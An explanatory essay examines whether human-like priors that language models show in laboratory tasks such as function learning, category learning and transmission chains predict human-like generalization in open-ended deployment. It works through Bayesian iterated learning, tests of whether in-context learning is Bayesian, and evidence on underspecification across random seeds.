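# Whether human-like priors in simple laboratory tasks predict human-like generalization by AI in open-ended settings

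## What the laboratory tasks measure and what is inferred from them

Inductive inference is reasoning from limited observations to a conclusion they do not guarantee. Psychologists study it with small tasks in which a person extends a curve from a few points, or sees a few members of a category and picks out the rest. They use the answers to infer what the person expected before seeing anything. Researchers now give the same tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the answers often resemble people's. It is much less clear whether that resemblance predicts what a model will do in a situation that nobody laid out in advance.

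### Why the data do not settle the answer

The line y = x passes through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and reaches height 4 at x = 4. The curve y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through the same points for any number c, because the added term is zero at x = 1, 2 and 3. Its height at x = 4 is 4 + 6c, which is 10 when c = 1 and can take any value as c varies. The three points therefore put no limit on the height at x = 4, even if they were measured exactly. Most people would still predict a height of 4 without hesitating, so something other than the data must account for their prediction.

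An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one generalization over others that fit the same data. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition from machine learning, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Griffiths (2008), in *Using Category Structures to Test Iterated Learning as a Method for Identifying Inductive Biases*, defines the biases more narrowly, as assumptions about the world. Mitchell's definition is safer here because different causes could produce the same answers. A learner might favour straight lines because it assumes that most things in the world are proportional, or because its memory can hold only a slope.

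A prior is one way to describe an inductive bias. It is a probability distribution over hypotheses that a learner holds before seeing the data at hand. Bayes' rule gives the way a prior combines with data:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as one particular curve, and d is the data. P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis h′ that the learner considers, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

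Suppose a learner considers only the line and the curve above, with prior probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Both fit the three points exactly, so their likelihoods are equal and cancel, leaving the posterior probabilities at 0.95 and 0.05. A fourth point at height 10 would rule out the line, and the prior would no longer matter. Experimenters therefore use data that several hypotheses fit equally well, so that the learner's choice among them reflects only the prior.

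These tasks yield an elicited prior, a distribution that the experimenter reconstructs from answers given under one particular procedure. It does not follow that the learner computes anything with Bayes' rule, or that the bias is innate. In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) name biological constraints, a general preference for simplicity and earlier experience of the subject matter as possible sources of the bias, and expect a mixture of all three in many cases.

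### Three tasks for people

All three of the following tasks are toy paradigms, meaning laboratory tasks with few dimensions and a known set of possible answers.

In a function-learning experiment, the participant learns how one quantity depends on another. A typical program shows a bar, the participant adjusts a second bar to the height that seems to go with the first bar's length, and the program then shows the correct height. After some dozens of trials, the feedback stops and new lengths appear, some between the old ones (interpolation) and some beyond them (extrapolation). *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews half a century of such work. People learn rising lines more easily than falling ones, and lines more easily than most curves. Relations that change direction are harder, and cyclic ones are harder still. In one experiment it covers,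 participants missed the true value by an average of 0.18 for a line, 0.28 for a quadratic curve and 0.68 for a cyclic one.

Lucas and colleagues argue that extrapolation is a more revealing test than interpolation, because quite different theories of learning can produce the same pattern of interpolation errors, while prior beliefs have more influence on judgments far from the training points. Those judgments tend towards straight lines with a positive slope that pass through zero. Even people trained on a quadratic curve make predictions that fall, on average, between the true curve and straight lines through the nearest training points.

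This regularity is real, but it depends partly on the procedure, since it comes mostly from experiments that present the points one at a time. When people see all the points at once in a scatter plot, they can learn and extend quite complicated curves. Labels can also matter. In a study that Lucas and colleagues describe, firefighters learned two different relations between wind, slope and the spread of a fire, one for ordinary forest fires and another for fires that crews light on purpose to limit later damage.

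A classic, standardized task in category learning dates from 1961, when Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins split eight objects into two categories of four. The objects differ in three two-valued features, for instance shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). There are 70 ways to choose the four members of a category, but these reduce to six types if one ignores which feature plays which role and which group counts as the category.

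Type I depends on a single feature, such as all squares against all triangles. Type II depends on a combination of two features. For example, black squares and white triangles belong to the same category, and size is irrelevant. Types III, IV and V each follow a one-feature rule with exceptions, so all three features matter to some degree. In Type VI all three matter equally, and the participant has to memorize the objects or find an obscure odd-even rule. On each trial the participant sees an object, assigns it to a category and learns whether the answer was right.

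Shepard and his colleagues, with only six participants, found Type I the easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V at about the same level, and Type VI the hardest. *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated the experiment with 120 students, forty for each type, and found the same order. The students needed on average 44 trials to master Type I, 85 for Type II and between 122 and 134 for Types III, IV and V.

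The result is famous because of where Type II falls in the order of difficulty. Models in which people generalize by overall similarity predict that Type II should be harder than Types III to V, since its members look less alike. People find it easier, apparently because they can ignore the irrelevant feature. A learner that reproduces the human order is therefore not relying on overall similarity alone.

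But Type II's place in the order of difficulty varies between studies. Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, list many replications and several exceptions. Type II becomes harder than Types III and IV when the features are hard to attend to separately, and harder than Type IV when people learn the categories incidentally, without feedback. Morgan and Johansen replaced the geometric shapes with drawings of rocket ships that differed in wings, stripe and booster. Their participants did clearly worse on Types II, V and VI than the students of Nosofsky and colleagues, although the logical structure was identical. They conclude that the classic shapes are unusually well suited to short verbal rules. Type I is fairly reliably the easiest and Type VI the hardest, but the order of the other types depends on the pictures and the instructions.

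The last of the three tasks is the transmission chain, in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's input. The encyclopedia entry *Iterated Learning* (Smith, 2025) traces it back at least to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 had people reproduce a story or picture from memory and passed each reproduction on to the next person. When learners infer a hypothesis from the data, such as a grammar or a function, the procedure is called iterated learning. The method is useful because small individual biases accumulate. If the learners follow Bayes' rule and share a prior, a long enough chain produces hypotheses in proportion to that prior, whatever the first learner saw.

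In 2007, Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky ran an experiment, which Lucas and colleagues also review, in which chains of people learned functions. The first person in each chain learned from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random scatter of points. Each later person learned from the previous person's test answers, through nine generations. Of 32 chains, 28 ended with a rising line, including most of those that started with a falling line or random points. Three ended with a falling line. People therefore appear to give rising lines most of the prior probability and falling lines a little.

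Griffiths and colleagues had run chains on the six category types the year before, using each participant's choices to generate that participant's later trials. On each trial, participants saw two members of a species of amoeba and picked the full set of four from the fifteen sets that contained both. The researchers excluded participants who seemed to be clicking at random, which left 69 of 117. The table lists the estimated priors from this experiment beside the error rates from the learning experiment of Nosofsky and colleagues. The last column shows each type's prior divided by the number of categories that belong to the type.

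| Type | What decides membership | Errors while learning | Categories of this type | Prior, whole type | Prior, each category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | one feature | 1.0% | 6 | 0.687 | 0.115 |
| II | two features in combination | 3.2% | 6 | 0.136 | 0.023 |
| III | one feature, with exceptions | 6.1% | 24 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| IV | one feature, with exceptions | 6.5% | 8 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| V | one feature, with exceptions | 7.5% | 24 | 0.079 | 0.003 |
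| VI | all three features equally | 14.3% | 2 | 0.039 | 0.020 |

The two measures of human bias agree well on the easiest of the six category types but disagree on the hardest. Type VI is by far the hardest to learn, yet a single Type VI category gets almost as much prior probability as a single Type II category, and several times as much as any category of Types III to V. Griffiths and colleagues identify Type VI as the one possible exception to the fit with earlier work. The difference arises plausibly because their display kept the examples and all the candidate sets in view, so participants didn't have to memorize anything, and memorizing is most of what makes Type VI hard. The objects also differed, with amoebae in one experiment and squares and triangles in the other.

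### The same tasks in a prompt

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Given a text, it returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts a huge body of existing text well. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using worked examples or rewards, so that the model answers questions and follows instructions. To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random each draw is.

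An experimenter can present almost any simple laboratory task to a model as a text prompt. A function-learning prompt might list pairs of numbers and end with an x whose y is missing. A category-learning prompt might list "large black square: A" and "small white triangle: B" and then ask about a new object. To run a chain, the experimenter pastes the model's answer into a fresh prompt as the next round's data, as in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024).

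The examples in such a prompt change the model's answers without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. In-weights learning happens when training changes the answers by altering the weights. Twenty points on a falling line in a prompt will affect only the answers to that prompt, whereas training on thousands of falling lines could change how the model handles every later prompt. Almost all the comparisons with people use in-context learning, since it takes little compute and works on models whose weights are secret.

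Converting a laboratory task from a screen display to a text prompt changes the task. A person judges the length of a bar, while the model receives digits. The prompt also usually contains all the examples at once, which is closer to the scatter plot than to the trial-by-trial procedure behind most of the human findings, so it is unclear which human result to compare with. Psychologists have also published on the six category types for sixty years, so a model's training data may well include descriptions of them and their order of difficulty.

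### From matching answers to behaviour

Suppose that a model nevertheless extends curves as people do, and that the prior an experimenter reconstructs from its answers resembles the human one. This is a matched prior. To get from there to a prediction about how an AI system will behave at work takes three steps:

1. The model's answers in the task match people's answers.
2. The match reflects a stable property of the model, one that survives a change of wording, format or temperature.
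3. That property governs what the model does in open-ended settings, where neither the possible actions nor the relevant features are fixed in advance.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and success at one does not establish the next. An experimenter can check the match directly after specifying what has to agree. Matching the order of the six types is a much weaker test than matching the probabilities in the table. Testing stability requires many versions of the same task, and expectations should be modest, since replacing triangles with rocket ships was enough to change how well people learned. Showing that the property governs open-ended behaviour requires observing that behaviour. In the amoeba experiment, the participant chose among fifteen sets built from three features, all of them on the screen. An AI agent clearing out a company's old files has no such list, and part of its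 job is to notice that an email from the legal department means that some of them must not be touched.

Many uses don't require the last step. For example, a psychologist who pilots a new category-learning experiment on a model before paying for human participants only needs the model to match people on tasks of that sort.

Designs that rely on AI imitating human reasoning need the AI to generalize as people do in open-ended settings. Suppose a hospital lets a model handle purchasing and tells it to keep costs down. On ordinary days, "buy the cheapest" and "buy the cheapest that is safe for patients" lead to the same orders, just as a line and a curve can pass through the same three points. The orders differ when a supplier offers a batch of doubtful safety at half price. Nobody can list every such case in advance, so the designers count on the model to extend the instruction as a sensible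 employee would. Some proposals in AI safety go further and use the imitation itself as the safeguard, with the system predicting what a careful person would decide and acting on that prediction. Both approaches depend on the model's inductive bias in situations far from anything the designers have tested. A preference for rising lines in a laboratory task is evidence that they can rely on that bias only if the same bias also shapes the model's decisions in the hospital.

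## How transmission chains recover a prior, and what they assume

The priors that Griffiths and colleagues estimated for the six category types rest on a theorem that a long chain of Bayesian learners reproduces their shared prior. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) prove this in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, but the hypotheses in their proof don't have to be languages and could equally be curves or categories.

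### Why the chain settles on the prior

Each learner in the chain receives data d from the previous learner and draws a hypothesis h from the posterior P(h | d), choosing each hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior. A learner who assigns probability 0.9 to a line and 0.1 to a curve therefore picks the curve one time in ten. The learner then produces new data from P(d | h), and the next learner sees only those data.

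The hypotheses therefore form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. A stationary distribution of such a chain is one that a further step leaves unchanged. To see that the prior is stationary, suppose that some learner holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. That learner's data then have probability P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h), which is the denominator of Bayes' rule. The next learner chooses a hypothesis h′ with probability

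Σ P(h′ | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h′) P(h′) = P(h′)

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by P(d). The second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h′ add up to one. So the next learner also holds each hypothesis with its prior probability, and so does everyone after that.

A chain that starts elsewhere will approach the same distribution, provided it cannot get stuck, because the prior influences every step while the starting data enter only at the first. Griffiths and Kalish point out that this procedure is Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method that samples from the joint distribution of two quantities by drawing each in turn, given the current value of the other. Here the two quantities are the hypothesis and the data. Statisticians use the method when they cannot draw from a distribution directly, and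 experimenters likewise cannot draw directly from a person's prior.

In a small example, there are two hypotheses, A with prior 0.8 and B with prior 0.2, and the data are a single digit, 0 or 1. The digit is 1 with probability 0.3 under A and 0.7 under B. A learner who sees a 1 gives A a posterior of 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63, and a learner who sees a 0 gives it 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.90. The next learner therefore chooses A with probability 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.82 if the previous learner held A, and 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.71 if the previous learner held B.

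If the first person in the chain holds B, the probability of holding A is 0.71 for the next learner, 0.79 for the one after, and 0.80 for every learner after that. If the first person holds A, the probability falls to 0.80 just as quickly.

### Learners who always pick the likelier hypothesis

If the only change is that each learner chooses the hypothesis with the higher posterior probability, the chain no longer recovers the prior. A's posterior probability is 0.63 after a 1 and 0.90 after a 0, so every learner chooses A. The probability of choosing A therefore settles at 1.00, although every learner gives B a prior probability of 0.2.

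The table gives the share of learners who hold A once the chain has settled, for three priors. In the last column, each learner passes on two digits instead of one.

| Prior of A | Sampling learners | Maximizing learners, one digit | Maximizing learners, two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When learners sample, the experimenter can read the prior directly from the chain, regardless of the number of digits. When learners maximize, very different priors can produce the same result. If a one-digit chain settles at 1.00, the experimenter can conclude only that the prior of A is above 0.7. At a prior of 0.60, the learners follow the digit, and their preference for A does not appear in the chain at all.

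Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, used this difference to show that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. An earlier paper of the same name, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives an example. A language in their model assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, which allows 256 languages. A language is completely regular if all four meanings share a class. The learners have only a slight preference for regularity, with any one regular language having 1.7 times the prior probability of any one language that puts every meaning in a different class. The four regular languages together have a prior probability of about 2 per cent. When maximizing learners pass on ten examples at each step, those four languages make up 58 per cent of the distribution that the chain settles into. With three examples, they make up 84 per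 cent.

In the lecture slides *Innateness and culture*, Kirby compares a strong and a weak bias in this model and concludes that the strength of the resulting regularity is independent of the strength of the bias. Often, only the order in which the prior ranks the languages matters.

Most of the human function-learning chains ended with a rising line. If people sample from their posteriors, this shows that rising lines have most of the prior probability. If people instead pick the most probable hypothesis, a much milder preference for rising lines might have produced the same result. Griffiths and Kalish defend the sampling assumption by citing many experiments on probability matching, in which people choose options in proportion to how likely they are. That is decent evidence that people sample, but it doesn't carry over to language models.

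### Which assumptions hold for a language model

The theorem requires every learner to have the same prior, to know how each hypothesis produces data, and to sample from the posterior. The chain also has to be long enough to converge to the prior, and it must not be able to get stuck in a subset of the hypotheses.

A language model meets the shared-prior requirement better than people do. The experimenter can use the same weights and instructions at every step, and can open a fresh prompt so that nothing else carries over. People differ, and Smith lists chains of people with different biases as an open question. But the prior that a model's chain recovers depends on both the weights and the instructions. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, likewise define a model's prior as the product of its training text and the task instructions in the prompt.

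It is harder to ensure that learners know how hypotheses produce data. Suppose the learners in the example still produce a 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7, but each believes the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. They then treat a single digit as stronger evidence than it is. Even if they sample perfectly, the chain settles at 0.69 instead of 0.80. Similarly, a model may not treat twenty pairs of numbers in its prompt as the output of a copy of itself. It might respond as if they were laboratory measurements or a school exercise with a neat answer, and the experimenter cannot directly find out which.

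A model can run a hundred steps in minutes, but the number of steps a chain needs depends on how informative the data are. If A and B produced a 1 with probabilities 0.01 and 0.99, each learner would nearly always recover the previous learner's hypothesis. In a chain started at B, the probability of A would then have reached only 0.37 after ten steps, on its way to 0.80. In the extreme case, the learner reproduces the data exactly and the chain never leaves its starting point. Griffiths and Kalish call such a state a sink. Experimenters can detect the problem by starting chains from very different data and checking whether they converge.

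Of the theorem's assumptions, sampling from the posterior fits a language model least well, because temperature acts on tokens and not on hypotheses. At a temperature of 1, the software draws each token with the probability that the model gives it. If those probabilities match a Bayesian learner's forecasts, the theorem still applies, even if the model never selects a hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish show that their analysis of the data in the chain also covers learners who average over hypotheses. The distribution of the data then converges to the one that the prior implies, so in the example a 1 appears in 38 per cent of cases.

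At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token. In the example, the forecast probability of another 1 is 0.45 after a 1 and 0.34 after a 0. Both are below one half, so the model always outputs 0. A maximizing learner, by contrast, always chooses A but then samples its data from A, so 1s make up 30 per cent of the data. Ren and colleagues similarly note that a very low temperature removes the variety that a hypothesis should produce in its data. Intermediate temperatures can also distort the result. At a temperature of 0.5, 1s make up 26 per cent of the chain's output. No prior over A and B could produce so few, because even complete certainty of A gives 30 per cent.

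Temperature does, however, affect which rule the model produces if the prompt asks it to write out a rule before applying it, because the model generates the rule as tokens. Ren and colleagues use such a task, in which the model reads examples and states the rule behind them. Most function and category tasks ask only for the next answer.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian at all?

This method assumes that a model predicts at least roughly as a Bayesian learner would. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested that assumption in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and rejected it.

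Their test uses the martingale property. After n observations, a model's forecast for the next observation must equal its forecast for any later one, given the same n observations:

P(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k ≥ 1

A model cannot learn anything from data it has made up. In the two-hypothesis example, a Bayesian learner who has seen a single 1 forecasts another 1 with probability 0.447. If the learner then invents a 1 as the next digit, its forecast of a 1 for the digit after that rises to 0.531. If it invents a 0, the forecast falls to 0.380. Weighted by the probability of each invented digit, the average is 0.447 × 0.531 + 0.553 × 0.380 = 0.447, the same as the original forecast.

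Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients. Results are in for 50 of them, and the company has a language model generate the other 50 to decide whether to stop early. The generated results add no information about the drug, so if they shift the model's average forecast, the company will be acting on made-up evidence.

Observations are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. A Bayesian learner who treats observations as independent draws from one unknown source satisfies this condition. Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that any forecaster whose forecasts are exchangeable behaves as if it had a prior and updated it by Bayes' rule. Every exchangeable forecaster has the martingale property, so a model without it is not Bayesian in this sense, though the property alone doesn't guarantee that a model is.

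The researchers gave each model a set of observations, repeatedly had it generate more, and computed statistics that should stay near zero. They then checked whether these statistics fell inside the 95 per cent interval from an ordinary Bayesian model given the same procedure. The models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
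|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones, with a 1 in 30, 50 or 70 per cent of cases | 50 | 25 | Most models inside the interval, GPT-4 outside it at 30 and 50 per cent |
| The same | 50 | 100 | Deviations more frequent |
| Numbers from a bell curve with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly outside |
| Patients described in words, with or without a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both outside |

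As evidence accumulated, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few observations. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to Bayes' rule.

The deviations over long runs are the least surprising. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of deviating at each observation, it has a 63 per cent chance of deviating at least once in a run of 100. A transmission chain mostly avoids this, because each step opens a new prompt and asks for only a few answers. The short-run failures are more troubling, and the models that failed include GPT-4, which researchers have since used to run chains. On the zeros and ones, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training on instructions may be the reason. If so, the models people actually use fit the theorem worst. The data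 sets were small and artificial, though, and all these models are now several generations old.

The Bayesian account also has considerable support. Xie and colleagues argued in 2021 that the examples in a prompt let a model infer a hidden task, and that its answer is then roughly the Bayesian prediction for that task. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models start with skewed expectations about coins but revise them broadly as Bayes' rule requires once the prompt contains enough flips. The skewed expectations are not a problem for a transmission chain, because its purpose is to recover them.

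Ren and colleagues extend Xie's argument to chains but reach a different conclusion from Griffiths and Kalish. They argue that when a model's examples come from another copy of itself, the model in effect picks the most probable hypothesis and generates data from it. On that account, the model is a maximizing learner, and a long chain ends at a peak of the prior. They call this bias amplification and warn that even a hypothesis only slightly less probable than the best one will vanish.

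So two accounts that both treat the model as Bayesian imply different things about what its chain would reveal. Ren and colleagues' step from forecasting to picking a hypothesis is reasonable when the examples strongly favor one, but doubtful for the ambiguous data that experimenters choose on purpose. After a single 1 in the example, a Bayesian forecaster gives another 1 a probability of 0.45, whereas a learner committed to A gives it 0.30. Ren and colleagues say that their assumptions do not hold exactly for every system, but that the theory should capture broad trends.

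Later work mostly concedes that the exact claim is false. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that reordering the examples in a prompt can change the answer, because the network reads each token with its position. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this dependence on position a clear violation of exchangeability and handles it by permuting the examples at prediction time. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) points to a weaker standard, under which a model with the martingale property has something that works like a posterior, even if it is not a classical Bayesian one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) keeps the Bayesian account but requires exchangeability only of the data in a task, not of the network. Its account therefore describes the ideal forecaster and leaves open how close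 any real model comes.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* proposes measuring how close a model is to Bayesian by code length, the number of bits needed to record the data using the model's forecasts. A model can violate exchangeability and still need almost as few bits as a Bayesian forecaster. This standard is sensible for prediction but too lenient for chains. Forecasting 0.56 where the correct figure is 0.50 adds only about 0.01 bits per observation, yet a smaller error can greatly change where a chain settles. Suppose each learner in the two-hypothesis example chooses A one percentage point less often than Bayes' rule requires. The original chain then settles at 0.79 instead of 0.80, but the slow chain, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, settles at 0.63. Approximately Bayesian learners are therefore good enough only when the starting point quickly stops affecting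 the chain.

### What a chain shows if the learner is not Bayesian

Before Griffiths and Kalish bring in Bayes' rule, they analyse chains of learners who follow any fixed procedure. Such a chain still has a stationary distribution, and if it has no dead ends it will reach it. With two hypotheses, the share of A is

P(B → A) / (P(B → A) + P(A → B))

where P(B → A) is the probability that a learner ends up with A after receiving data from someone who held B. If a model turns rising lines into falling ones 2 per cent of the time, and falling lines into rising ones 18 per cent of the time, the chain will show rising lines in 0.18 / 0.20 = 90 per cent of cases. The cause might be an expectation about the world, a habit of copying the first few numbers, or a tendency to round upwards. The chain gives the same 90 per cent for all of them.

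That figure still shows which answers persist when the model repeatedly works from its own output, which is useful to know about any system that revises its own drafts or trains on its own text. But we can't assume that combining it with new data, as we would a prior, will predict the model's next answer.

Experimenters can check whether that use is justified without settling the dispute about Bayes. They can change how many examples each step passes on. A chain of sampling learners should still settle on the same distribution, while the table shows how far the result can move for maximizing learners. A more direct check is to combine the chain's distribution with fresh data by Bayes' rule and compare the result with the model's answers when it sees those data in a single prompt. If the two agree over many data sets, the distribution works as a prior for that task, whatever goes on inside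 the network. If they don't, the distribution is specific to one combination of instructions, temperature and number of examples, and it could resemble the human result only because two different mechanisms both happen to favour rising lines.

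## How much a match on a small task can support in principle

Suppose an experimenter avoids every problem with transmission chains, measures exactly how much probability a model gives to rising and falling lines, and finds that people give them the same probabilities. The match covers only the hypotheses that the task can tell apart, and the model may still differ from people in any situation the task left out.

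### Two learners that no laboratory test separates

If the bars in a function-learning task are always grey, a complete hypothesis still has to cover red bars. The variable c stands for colour, with c = 0 for grey and c = 1 for red. The table gives two learners' priors over four complete hypotheses.

| Line for grey bars (c = 0) | Line for red bars (c = 1) | Learner 1 | Learner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
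| rising | rising | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| rising | falling | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| falling | falling | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| falling | rising | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Both learners give a rising line for grey bars a probability of 0.90 (0.88 + 0.02 for learner 1 and 0.10 + 0.80 for learner 2), but for red bars learner 1 gives a rising line 0.89 and learner 2 gives it 0.15. The 0.90 is a marginal probability, which is the probability of one part of a hypothesis summed over all possibilities for the rest. Every prior that an experimenter elicits in a toy paradigm is a marginal of a much larger prior.

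More grey bars don't help. Write g for the grey line, r for the red line and d for data from grey bars only. The data depend on g alone, so Bayes' rule gives

P(g, r | d) = P(g | d) P(r | g)

and the last factor is the same before and after the data. After a thousand grey points on a rising line, both learners are practically certain about grey bars. Learner 1 then gives a rising line for red bars a probability of 0.88 / 0.90 = 0.98, and learner 2 gives it 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11. A transmission chain that uses only grey bars cannot separate them either, because it recovers the same marginal for both.

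The number of untested objects grows quickly with the number of features. There are 256 ways to divide the eight objects of the classic category-learning task into members and non-members. A fourth feature adds eight objects, and each of the 256 divisions can extend to them in 256 ways. With twenty features added to the original three, the original eight objects make up about a millionth of the possible objects.

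Something less visible than a colour can also play the role of c. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) imagine two learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must guess which other strings are. One guesses "3,4 -> 5" because it is thinking of the number line, while the other guesses "3,4 -> 3" because it favours strings that share characters with the example. An experimenter who had only the number line in mind might never include a string on which the two learners disagree.

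The marginal argument is right that a match on a small task cannot guarantee agreement elsewhere, but it does not establish how often learners like learner 2 occur. The same argument applies to two people, and we trust colleagues without testing them in every possible situation.

### Identically trained models that behave differently

Machine learning research has produced a fair amount of evidence on how much a match on a small task can support. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning training-like examples that the developers kept back for testing.

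D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic as an example. In a standard model, each infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.1 per day if β = 0.2 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.6 and D = 2. In a town of 100,000 people, however, the first epidemic peaks at about 15,300 simultaneous infections and the second at about 1,500. The researchers got widely different forecasts just by changing the fitting program's starting value of D.

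They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary photographs the copies averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones.

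Their experiment with the language model BERT is closer to the present question because the models matched people. The researchers trained 100 versions to rate how similar two sentences are, and every version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. They then measured how closely each version's associations between occupations and gender followed the real share of women in those occupations. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so nearly equal agreement with people on the main task did not determine this other bias.

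*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest real counterpart to learners 1 and 2, small language models trained to turn statements into questions. All the training questions fit two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving the first one. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" They give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark". Moving the main auxiliary verb gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while moving the first gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The researchers trained each model with 80 random seeds. In one setting, most of the larger models scored 100 per cent on sentences that separate the two rules, while some scored 0 per cent because they had consistently learned to move the first auxiliary verb.

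Similar results keep appearing in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model with six different seeds. Error rates across the seeds differed by 0.04 percentage points on clean audiobook recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings. The seed that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. A larger model showed the same pattern over three seeds, with differences of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

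But underspecification is worse in some settings than in others. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds in each of 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed is 0.02, and 90% of the gaps are at most 0.16. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trace the split between the two question rules to the training sentences. Complex sentences push models towards the main-verb rule, and varied sentences make them apply some rule consistently. Seeds disagree most at intermediate levels of both complexity and variety. More data also reduced the seed's relative importance in Ginjala and colleagues' study. With 460 hours of speech, the seed mattered more than the degree of audio compression on 23 of 30 measures of unequal accuracy between groups of speakers, but on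 only 6 with 960 hours of more varied speech.

Adding one unfamiliar test does not reliably show how a model will generalize to others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other collections of sentence pairs. After controlling for accuracy on the original collection, they found no consistent relation between success on one new collection and success on another. For the same two collections, the relation could be positive in one model and negative in another. The study covers a single task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for today's largest systems.

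All these models shared their training data and most of their design. A language model and a person differ in far more than a random seed, which leaves more room for hidden differences. Commercial models partly reduce this problem because users of a given version normally share one set of trained weights, so testers can find out which rule that version learned. The next version may still learn a different rule and get the same laboratory scores.

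### When agreement in one place is evidence about another

A match between human and AI priors on a small task can support a prediction about open-ended settings if the cause of the match also operates in those settings. For example, two doctors who trained at the same hospital and treat sore throats alike will probably treat rashes alike too. Their agreement on sore throats is evidence that their shared training shaped how they treat patients, and it probably shaped how they treat rashes as well. If they agreed only because both followed the instructions on the packet, their agreement would not be evidence about rashes.

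Shared text is the most obvious candidate, since people wrote what the model learned from. It should produce agreement where text is plentiful. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds come to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. The larger models converged again late in training, while the smaller ones never did. The study compared models with each other, not with people, but it suggests that text constrains a model most where there is plenty of it. Far more text covers ordinary purchasing than covers an AI agent with access to a hospital's ordering system and a supplier who has worked out how to mislead it.

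People and models may also match because they learn from the same world. If many quantities rise together, any learner with enough experience will learn to expect rising lines. This should make people and models agree about what will happen, but not necessarily about what to do. Both can learn from experience how often a cheap infusion pump fails, but the failure rate doesn't determine how large a saving would justify the risk.

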